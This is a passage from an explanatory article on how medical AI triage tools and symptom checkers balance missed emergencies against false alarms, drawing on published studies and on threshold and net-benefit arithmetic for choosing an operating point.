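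The seriousness of the errors in the last row depends on how far each tool moved the patients. The tool without rules placed nearly all of its under-triaged level 1 patients at level 2, which is still for high-risk patients who should not wait. Someone at home would need to go to the emergency department at either level. The tool with rules placed 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or below, where they could wait much longer. A one-level error in the Nigerian test was more serious than most one-level errors for level 1 patients here, because it changed an immediate referral into a later one.

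### The balance of misses and false alarms

Language models did not consistently favour precision over recall in these tests. Llama 3.1 8B favoured precision in the Nigerian cases, as did most models in NOHARM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards recall in the Nigerian cases, as did the newer models in Yamin and colleagues' tests of emergencies. The task may explain part of the difference. A model can easily omit something from an open-ended plan that should contain many actions, but a model choosing a level of urgency can avoid missing emergencies by choosing the highest one.

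Several models also erred towards the middle of the scale, which produces misses among the sickest patients and false alarms among the healthiest. ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the two middle levels. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ratings from six models also clustered at middle levels when the models read conversations between nurses and patients in stages. The models picked up relevant details as the conversations continued, but the probability they gave to the correct level fell.

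Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few very mild and very urgent cases. Another possible reason is that models choose a middle level of urgency when they are unsure but must name one, because that guess will usually be less far off. None of these studies tests either explanation. Under both, average accuracy would be a poor guide to safety, because the errors would fall mainly on the people for whom the advice matters most.

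The tests also contain far more emergencies than a public tool would receive. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports that six models chose the right level of care in 89% of responses and generally recognised emergencies. But 25 of the 50 cases were emergencies, so the models' precision would be much lower among the general public.

The next table applies the rates from Yamin and colleagues' comparison to the headache tool's 10,000 users, of whom 100 have a serious cause.

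| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 48 | 52 | about 990 | about 5% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | 94–100 | 0–6 | about 1,190–2,770 | about 3–8% |

ChatGPT Health would have low precision despite its low recall. The newer models would find about twice as many of the serious cases but raise roughly 200 to 1,800 more false alarms. These false alarm counts are probably all too high, because many of the non-emergencies in the test still needed a doctor within days, whereas most people with a headache do not. But even if the false alarm rates were only a tenth as high, every system would still send more people to the emergency department unnecessarily than it would find serious cases.

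## What changes when patients describe their own symptoms?

In a written test, the model reads a full description of the patient, and researchers score its answer. At home, people choose what to type, read the reply and decide what to do. The important measure is then the combined recall of the person and the tool, meaning the share of people with a condition who finish the conversation knowing that they may have it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues point out in *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* that researchers have usually tested people and tools separately, although the person makes the final decision.

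Suppose someone with bleeding around the brain types "bad headache" and leaves out that it came on suddenly. The chatbot lists migraine, tension headache and, third, bleeding around the brain, without a follow-up question about how the headache began. The user decides it's a migraine and goes to bed. The condition could have been caught at any of these steps, and the losses compound. If the headache tool warns 60 of 100 seriously ill users and half of those 60 act on it, only 30 get care because of the warning.

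### 95% alone, about a third with users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the best measurement of these losses. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including bleeding around the brain, gallstones and a common cold. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

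The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models or to join a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list.

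| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points because the model did not mention one in the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

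The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies a rate of a little under 50% for the control group. It was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions. All four groups did about equally poorly at choosing a level of care. They were right 43% of the time overall, and their errors tended towards care that was not urgent enough. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many participants with the wrong advice.

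Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the bleed to GPT-4o in similar words, as a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. That person received advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset matters, but a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign even without it, so the miss was partly GPT-4o's error.

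The second loss came from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

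Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a tool only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate its recall and could look for missed conditions in the wrong scenarios.

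The participants were healthy people working from a script, and some may have tried less hard than a sick person would. Lower effort can't explain why they did worse than the control group, which had the same task. But the 34.5% is not an estimate for current models, because all three models are old and the conversations took place between August and October 2024. Better medical knowledge alone would have helped little, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. To do better, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main concern harder to overlook. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, an August 2026 study of online participants' conversations with widely used models, still found weaknesses in how the models structured a medical conversation, and these were more apparent in longer conversations.

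### Do models ask before they advise?

In the headache example, one well-chosen question raised recall from 30% to 56% at the strictest threshold. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models ask such questions. It uses 500 cases, rebuilt from real medical conversations and written consultations, in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is either to ask for more information or to advise self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care.

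The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 of the cases, first with no instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. In 74 stages, the model should have asked for more information, which gives 814 replies across the 11 models. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the reply mainly did | No instruction | Short instruction |
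|---|---|---|
| Asked for the missing information | 155 (19%) | 273 (34%) |
| Advised a non-urgent appointment | 282 (35%) | 338 (42%) |
| Advised self-care or urgent care | 377 (46%) | 203 (25%) |

A model that gives advice too early can miss a condition because the user may leave before mentioning the symptom that would have changed the advice. The models gave better advice when they had everything the patient would eventually reveal. Without instructions, their average accuracy on the public half of the test was 59% at the final stage and 47% across all stages.

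These figures understate how often models ask questions at all. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user writes only that they feel dizzy, and GPT-5.5 advises them to sit down, lists the signs that would justify an ambulance, and then asks four questions. The researchers consider this a poor reply because a dizzy person may not reach the questions at the end. Someone worried about missed strokes might prefer it to a reply that only asked questions. GPT-5.5 also classified each reply by the single action it conveyed. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications in 95% and 85% of a sample, and the stricter reviewer disagreed most about replies that were cut short or began with a question.

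The benchmark also can't measure whether a model's question would have produced a useful answer, because the patient's next message is written in advance.

The models differed widely in how readily they advised urgent care. Of the 269 stages, 51 called for it. The published error rates imply these results without instructions:

| | Urgent cases found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
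| Gemini Pro | 28 of 51 | 6 | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 51 | 40 | 52% | 84% |

Gemini Pro had the higher precision but missed almost three times as many urgent cases. The test's limit of roughly 225 words per reply may explain part of its low recall, since it may have cut off advice that wordier models gave late in their replies.

### Ninety-eight patients in a clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system called AMIE on people who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston, whereas nobody in the tests described above was ill. AMIE leads the conversation. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, uses that list to choose its questions, and summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. This design aims to prevent the early loss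 of information in Bean and colleagues' experiment, where participants left things out and the model didn't ask.

One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors used medical records to decide each patient's final diagnosis. The precision figures are calculated on the assumption that every list was full.

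| Diagnoses counted | Final diagnosis included | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 of 98 | 56% | 56% |
| First three | 73 of 98 | 74% | 25% |
| First seven | 88 of 98 | 90% | 13% |

These are good results for a system that had no access to medical records and could not examine anyone. But they are weak evidence of how often it would miss a dangerous condition, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health.

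The final diagnoses are not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The clinician who saw the patient had received AMIE's list beforehand, and most clinicians who returned a survey had looked at it. If AMIE left out the true condition and the clinician accepted one of its suggestions, the case would count as a success. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 cases without a confirming test than in the 46 with one, although the difference was not significant.

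A supervising doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors added remarks three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care, neither of which a patient alone at home would have had. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, according to Schaekermann's announcement for Google, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

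The study had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE led to fewer missed conditions. Doctors who rated the lists without knowing their source found AMIE's and the clinicians' about equally good. But to hide the source, the researchers had first cut the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the clinician's. This removed whatever recall AMIE had gained from its longer lists.

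AMIE's own confidence would not have helped identify the misses, because it was unrelated to accuracy. It rose during the conversations whether or not the final list was right.

### What people did after a symptom check

All the patients in the AMIE study already had an appointment, so it could not test whether people seek care when they should. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,470 adults who were still deciding whether to seek care. They used the Ada symptom checker, a questionnaire-based tool, in the app of Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Ada's report listed likely conditions with their probabilities and recommended a level of care. Several of the researchers work for Ada.

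A third of the users changed their plans straight after reading the report. Three doctors later judged which level of care would have been appropriate for people who had not gone to an emergency department. Of these people, 30% had planned appropriate care before the assessment, 35% had an appropriate plan after reading the report but before seeing any booking options, and 64% eventually received appropriate care. Most of the improvement therefore came after the report, and may owe more to the easy booking of appointments than to the diagnoses. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many people would have changed their plans anyway.

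The emergency visits allow a rough estimate of recall. The doctors considered 95 of 132 visits appropriate. Ada had recommended emergency care before 39 of the visits, and 32 of those were appropriate, a precision of 82%. If no other visits followed such a recommendation, Ada had recommended emergency care before only 32 of the 95 appropriate visits, a recall of 34%. For many of the other 63, Ada may have recommended seeing a doctor the same day, its most common advice. The doctors' standard was also broad, since 40 of the 95 visits qualified only because the patient received a test or treatment that the emergency department provides.

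Some people did not follow correct advice. Of the users who had planned an emergency visit and then went elsewhere, 29 had a follow-up that doctors could judge. Two of these users should have gone to the emergency department, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, so a test of the software alone would have counted these cases as successes.

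The study is least informative about people whom Ada wrongly reassured. About 16,000 people completed an assessment, but the researchers know what they did next in only 721 cases. To join the study, users had to share their report with the network, which people planning to stay at home had little reason to do. Among all users, the share planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the assessment. The doctors could not judge even the cases of the 50 participants known to have stayed at home, because those people had no medical notes.

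Cotte and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which ordinary people using a symptom checker raised their triage accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. They recognised more emergencies, and under-triage did not rise. Software can therefore improve people's decisions, even though the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment did not.

### Long lists and false reassurance

A longer list helps patients only if they notice the right condition on it. None of these studies compared short lists with long ones. Bean and colleagues' participants struggled with two or three suggestions, so patients may find a list of seven even harder to use. Cotte and colleagues had no record of which conditions users opened in Ada's report.

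Patients may also be unable to recognise a weak answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to medical questions, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more complete and accurate. Fifteen raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that listing more conditions in an answer could make it less useful to the reader.

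Supporting evidence can make even wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians. When they judged that the source provided with a model's answer supported it, they accepted correct advice more often (77% vs. 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% vs. 92%). Patients have less medical knowledge to help them resist wrong advice, but they may not respond the same way as physicians.

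There is even less evidence about false reassurance. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, anxious people often said a chatbot had calmed them, and people who tended to put off seeing a doctor said it had prompted them to go. The interviews don't establish whether the calm was justified. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on following a chatbot's advice mostly recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did.

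Cotte and colleagues came closest to a follow-up. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five needed emergency care within the next 11 days, for problems such as complications of tonsillitis and worsening hepatitis. That rate is low, but the count could have missed people who went to a public hospital.

The harm also depends on what people would have done without the tool. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* examined 12,000 online assessments in which users reported symptoms of five life-threatening conditions, and found that 33.5% of the users had not intended to seek any medical care. If the same share applied to the headache tool, about 13 of the 40 people it misses would not have planned to see a doctor, and the tool would give them no reason to do so. The other 27 would have planned to get help, but a reassuring answer could persuade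 some of them to stay at home.

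## Which operating point suits a patient-facing tool?

The best operating point depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. Once someone quantifies this, they can calculate the threshold with simple arithmetic.

### From harms to a threshold

Let C_FN be the harm a miss does and C_FP the harm a false alarm does, and suppose that correct answers do no harm. If a person's probability of a serious cause is p, an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the better choice when

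p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold is 2%.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the equivalent rule for machine learning and stressed that it can be best to act as if something is true when it is probably false. A bank may reasonably block a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a tool may reasonably send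 someone to hospital for a bleed they probably don't have.

Elkan also warns against using different baselines to measure harm. Some people with bleeding around the brain die even with immediate treatment, so only the extra harm from not catching the bleed should count against a miss.

The next table applies the rule to the headache tool's four probability groups. Each weighted error total is the number of false positives plus 9 or 49 times the number of misses.

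| Groups flagged | Missed | False positives | Cost at 9 to 1 | Cost at 49 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 900 | 4,900 |
| 60% only | 70 | 20 | 650 | 3,450 |
| 20% and above | 40 | 140 | **500** | 2,100 |
| 5% and above | 10 | 710 | 800 | **1,200** |
| Everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The middle setting is best if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the loose one, which flags everyone with a probability of 5% or more, is best if a miss is 49 times as bad. The loose setting is best at any ratio between 19 and 919, because adding the 5% group brings 19 false positives for each case found and adding the last group brings 919. The choice therefore does not require an exact ratio, and two doctors who put it at 30 and 300 should both choose the loose setting.

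The rule also gives the ratio of harms that a chosen threshold implies. A developer who requires 90% certainty before the tool warns anyone is treating one false alarm as equal in harm to nine misses. Few people would defend that ratio for meningitis, but a developer can adopt it without noticing by instructing a model to give warnings only when its confidence is high.

Van Calster and colleagues reject two common shortcuts for choosing a threshold. One is to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ignores how much harm each kind of error does. The other is to set a minimum recall, such as 90%, which limits the number of misses but not the number of false positives. At 90% recall, the headache tool produces 710 false positives, and a less discriminating tool might produce several thousand.

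The rule also depends on calibration. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the threshold that minimised weighted errors for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, was 6% rather than 10%, which is consistent with its probabilities being too low. Flores and colleagues point out that calibration is needed only around the threshold, so a model could confuse a 60% risk with an 80% one and still make the right decision at a 10% threshold. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a developer can't just apply a 10% cut-off to a chatbot's probabilities.

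### Comparing tools by net benefit

Researchers often use net benefit to compare tools. It counts the cases a tool finds and subtracts the false positives, at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this to the net profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars.

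The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 users with headaches. It includes the weak model described earlier, which finds 30 serious cases and raises 570 false alarms.

| | Threshold 10% (9 to 1) | Threshold 2% (49 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache model, 20% and above | 44 | 57 |
| Headache model, 5% and above | 11 | 76 |
| Weak model | −33 | 18 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | −1,000 | −102 |

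At 9 to 1, the weak model is worse than no tool, even though it finds 30 people with a serious illness, and a reader could not tell this from its recall.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. At each threshold, the model flags people whose predicted risk is above it, so the headache model's curve shows a net benefit of 44 at 10% and 76 at 2%. If one tool has the highest curve at every threshold that reasonable people might choose, they can agree on the tool even if they disagree on the ratio.

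Vickers and colleagues give the example of an invented study of men with a raised PSA level, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has an aggressive cancer. A doctor could give all of them a biopsy or use a model to select some. The model was better unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was below about 2% or 3%, which would suit only a patient extremely worried about missing a cancer. At a 10% threshold, using the model was equivalent to sparing about 40 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing any aggressive cancers.

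The same calculation can be applied to the emergency advice that Yamin and colleagues compared. If the systems had the same error rates among the 10,000 headache users as in the test, ChatGPT Health would have a net benefit of about 28 at 49 to 1, and the three newer models would have between 37 and 76. At 9 to 1, all four would be worse than no tool. That probably underestimates the systems, since false alarms should be less common among ordinary headaches than in the test. With a tenth as many false alarms, all four would be better than no tool at 9 to 1, and the newer models would still have a clearly higher net benefit (63 to 87) than ChatGPT Health (37).

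### What the two errors do to people

Evidence on how much harm either error does in practice is poor. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four prospective studies of triage tools used by real patients. All four tools followed fixed rules, so the results may not apply to language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies defined both differently. No study followed patients over time or graded the severity of any harm.

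The highest under-triage rate comes from a Finnish study of 877 patients. Its researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found none that had compromised a patient's safety. A Dutch app gave advice that was not urgent enough in 14 of 126 cases, none of them involving life-threatening symptoms. These results are mildly reassuring about those tools, but the studies were too small to detect rare disasters. The argument that a missed condition can be very harmful rests mainly on what doctors know about the diseases, such as how quickly meningitis can kill.

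False alarms lead to visits and tests that people do not need. In the Dutch study, 60% of the users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it. Some tests carry risks, and waiting for a result can cause anxiety. Unnecessary visits also take up staff time, which can delay care for other patients. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, cites earlier research linking over-triage to crowded emergency departments.

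A small change in a threshold can have a large effect on a health service. Patients in England submitted 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. At that volume, one extra false alarm per 100 requests would add 83,000 false alarms a month.

People may also stop following the tool's advice. In an American study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some of them may not have needed to go. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) warns that over-triage may reduce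 trust further.

Lost trust would lower the combined recall of the person and the tool. The middle setting finds 60 seriously ill people, so if half of them act on the warning, 30 get care. The loose setting finds 90, but if its extra false alarms made users so sceptical that only a third acted, still only 30 would get care. No study in Alamoudi and colleagues' review measured whether trust falls in this way.

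### How many false alarms are too many?

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, and that a model should lower its threshold for urgent advice when a patient's history is incomplete. Yamin and colleagues note that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks already tolerate false alarms deliberately. Symptom checkers have also tended to be cautious, and *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* cites systematic reviews that found no evidence that this harms patients' safety. However, few studies have measured harm, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that there is none.

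Others object that over-triage can make a tool unsuitable for unsupervised use. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes an app for adults who walk into an emergency department. The app rarely missed an urgent patient, but it rated many non-urgent patients as urgent, especially those with headaches or low back pain. The researchers concluded that the app needs a clinician's supervision because it could make the department's urgent caseload look larger than it is and divert resources from patients who need them.

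The size of that problem depends on local capacity. For Nigerian primary care, Gabriel and Olawuyi set penalties that vary with how full the hospitals are. When hospitals have room, keeping an emergency patient at the health centre carries a 50-point penalty, and the penalty for an unnecessary referral is small. When hospitals are nearly full, immediately referring someone the centre could have treated carries an 8-point penalty, and the penalty for a missed emergency is more moderate. The right advice for the same patient can therefore differ between districts.

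The case for caution is stronger for sudden, treatable emergencies. People often don't recover from untreated meningitis, while an unnecessary examination rarely does lasting harm. If a false alarm leads only to a same-day examination, a ratio above 19 to 1 is easy to defend, and the headache tool should use its loose setting. Most of the people it warns will then be well. That burden is large but tolerable if a clinic can examine them quickly, and much less so if each of them spends a night in a crowded emergency department.

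Critics of over-triage are right, though, that many false alarms make no one safer. In *AcuityBench*, models often gave overly urgent advice for minor problems but still under-triaged some real emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did. Developers can cut false alarms for minor problems first, whatever ratio they choose for emergencies.

An incomplete history is a weaker reason to lower the threshold. The threshold depends on the harms of missed conditions and false alarms, which don't change because a patient has left something out. Missing information should affect the estimated probability. A user who types only "bad headache" has given the tool no reason to rule out a brain bleed, so a calibrated model would not put the risk close to zero. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a model that is overconfident when it has little information, but asking the user how suddenly the headache began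 would help more.

Average scores are a poor way to choose a patient-facing tool because the safest model may not have the highest average. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared models on messages from patients. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, did not have the best F1 averaged over the urgency categories. But with 12 worked examples to follow, it had the lowest under-triage rate of any system tested (5.3%) and recognised 98.4% of the cases that were urgent or worse.

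### Ruling out danger and confirming a disease

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the disease is likely enough to treat without further tests. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

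Suppose the threshold for bacterial meningitis were 1% for testing and 40% for treatment. A user with a headache and a 15% chance of meningitis should be examined and tested, but does not yet need treatment. A model that waits until it is 40% sure before mentioning meningitis would fail this user, because it would be using the treatment threshold to decide about testing.

A person at home can't do a lumbar puncture or give themselves intravenous antibiotics, so the main job of most patient-facing tools is to find people who should go in for testing. This requires high recall. High precision matters when someone is about to start a risky treatment based on a diagnosis, or when the tool might lead users to treat themselves, for example by taking leftover antibiotics or stopping a prescribed drug.

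A doctor who uses the same model can handle a longer list of conditions. If the model suggests a torn neck artery, the doctor can ask about neck pain, examine the patient and dismiss the idea within minutes. A patient can't check suggestions this way, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. Each extra disease name is therefore more likely to alarm or confuse a patient than a doctor. But neither can see which conditions the model left out, and a doctor might at least think of them independently.

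Doctors also have better information to give the model. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* cites results for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, on the test that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of the emergencies when given only symptoms and none when also given clinical data such as test results. The test included few emergencies, so these percentages are rough. But a threshold that is safe with a doctor's data may be too strict for a patient's description.

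### A separate threshold for each condition

A single threshold for every disease makes little sense, because some illnesses are more urgent than others. Babylon's symptom checker already considered severity when choosing which conditions to display. The table shows how far thresholds could differ. The ratios for meningitis and migraine are invented, but the one for bowel cancer follows from the 3% risk at which NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends an urgent referral.

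| Condition | Effect of a short delay | False alarms as bad as one miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis | May be fatal within hours | 99 | 1% |
| Bowel cancer | Small over days, larger over months | about 32 | 3% |
| Migraine | More pain | 1 | 50% |

The ratio depends on how much treatment helps as well as how severe the disease is, because finding a disease early is useful only if someone can then act on it. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If it prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth giving to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents two in ten, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same logic, a fatal disease with no treatment could have a higher threshold than a less serious one that doctors can cure if they catch it today.

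A tool that uses a separate threshold for each disease to decide whether someone needs care can miss people who do. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of bleeding around the brain, a 4% chance of meningitis and a 4% chance of a torn neck artery, and the tool advises care for any disease above 10%. None of the three is above 10%, so the tool gives no warning. But if only one of the three can be the cause, the user has a 12% chance of a serious illness and should see a doctor. The tool should add up the risks of all the conditions that need the same urgent response, and then decide which ones to name.

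A tool's advice can be much more sensitive than its diagnosis. It could tell a user with a sudden, severe headache to get examined today because such headaches occasionally have a dangerous cause, without claiming to know which. Naming one or two of the possible causes may help the user take the advice seriously, but listing ten could make the advice harder to notice.

A model can also have good recall for a disease and still give unsafe advice, for example by correctly listing meningitis and then recommending rest. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on invented Japanese cases and found that the model repeatedly failed to advise urgent care for dangerous combinations of symptoms. The researchers argue that testers should judge this failure separately from the quality of the answer, because fluent and plausible text can hide it.

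A patient-facing tool can recommend a step between staying at home and going to hospital. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's urgent health advice service, recommended a call with a nurse for a case of acute glaucoma, an eye emergency. The tested chatbots recommended going to hospital. The study counted the nurse call as under-triage but described it as a safety net.

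A low-burden intermediate step can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the headache tool sends everyone with a risk of at least 20% to hospital and offers the 600 people in the 5% group a call with a nurse. The nurses recognise 24 of the 30 seriously ill people in that group and send 57 healthy people to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms and a call counts as a tenth of one, the weighted total would be 401, compared with 500 for the best setting without nurses. The tool would miss 16 seriously ill people instead of 40. The benefit depends on nurses being available and good at asking questions, as does much of the value of any warning.

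### Who should set the ratio?

Doctors differ in how readily they act, even when they agree about the risk. In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 British GPs whether they would refer invented patients with possible bowel cancer. The best predictor of referral was how much a GP valued its benefits for patients. Seeing an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk did not significantly weaken the influence of the GPs' values. In earlier studies by the same team, GPs who were quick to refer for one type of cancer tended to be quick to refer for another, but their ability to pick out the right patients was not consistent across cancers.

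A chatbot's threshold affects everyone who uses it, not just one practice as a GP's unspoken threshold does. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio suits everybody, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may each need a different one. They recommend that developers or health services state their priorities explicitly, and that a tool without instructions should ask about them or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. Asking is impractical when a user has a sudden headache and can't judge how much a false alarm would matter, so the tool will usually have to rely on its default.

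Patients who have time to think about it tend to want very high recall. Women interviewed for the Swedish study *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* preferred more false alarms to a missed cancer. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) measured a similar preference by asking patients and healthcare professionals to choose between two bowel scans. One scan would find more disease but also raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy.

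| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms accepted for one more cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| False alarms accepted for one more person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

These are medians, and 4,250 was the highest number offered. For cancer, 38% of the patients would not give up the more sensitive scan no matter how many false alarms it raised.

A symptom checker should not use these numbers directly. Both cancer ratios are above 919, so the headache tool would have to send all 10,000 users for an examination. The participants had heard that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one person in 500. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found, which the typical patient probably did not mean to accept. When the researchers explained the harms again, 16 of the 47 participants who had accepted any number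 of false alarms for cancer changed their minds.

The number of false alarms per case that patients would accept differs greatly between cancer and polyps, partly because the study assumed that 0.2% of people had cancer and 25% had polyps. The loss of specificity they would accept differs much less: for the same ten-point gain in sensitivity, the typical patient would give up 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. Some participants may have been responding to the percentages rather than the counts.

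Patients accepted more false alarms than professionals did in both scenarios, although the study is weaker evidence of how large the difference is. A developer who consults only doctors will therefore probably set the threshold higher than patients would want. But patients were choosing for themselves and did not have to consider the other people waiting for a colonoscopy. A health service does, so it has good reason to set the default together with patients and emergency staff, and to publish the ratio it chose. Agreeing on a range is a workable way to begin. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries could not agree on one threshold for ADNEX, but agreed that any reasonable one lay between 5% and 40%.

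Users could then adjust the default where the consequences fall mainly on them. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula, the threshold doubles, for example from 10% to 20%, for a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much. This kind of adjustment suits someone deciding with a doctor whether to take a drug for years better than it suits someone using a headache tool, because a user who asks for fewer warnings cannot know which warning they will lose.

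## How can developers set a language model's operating point?

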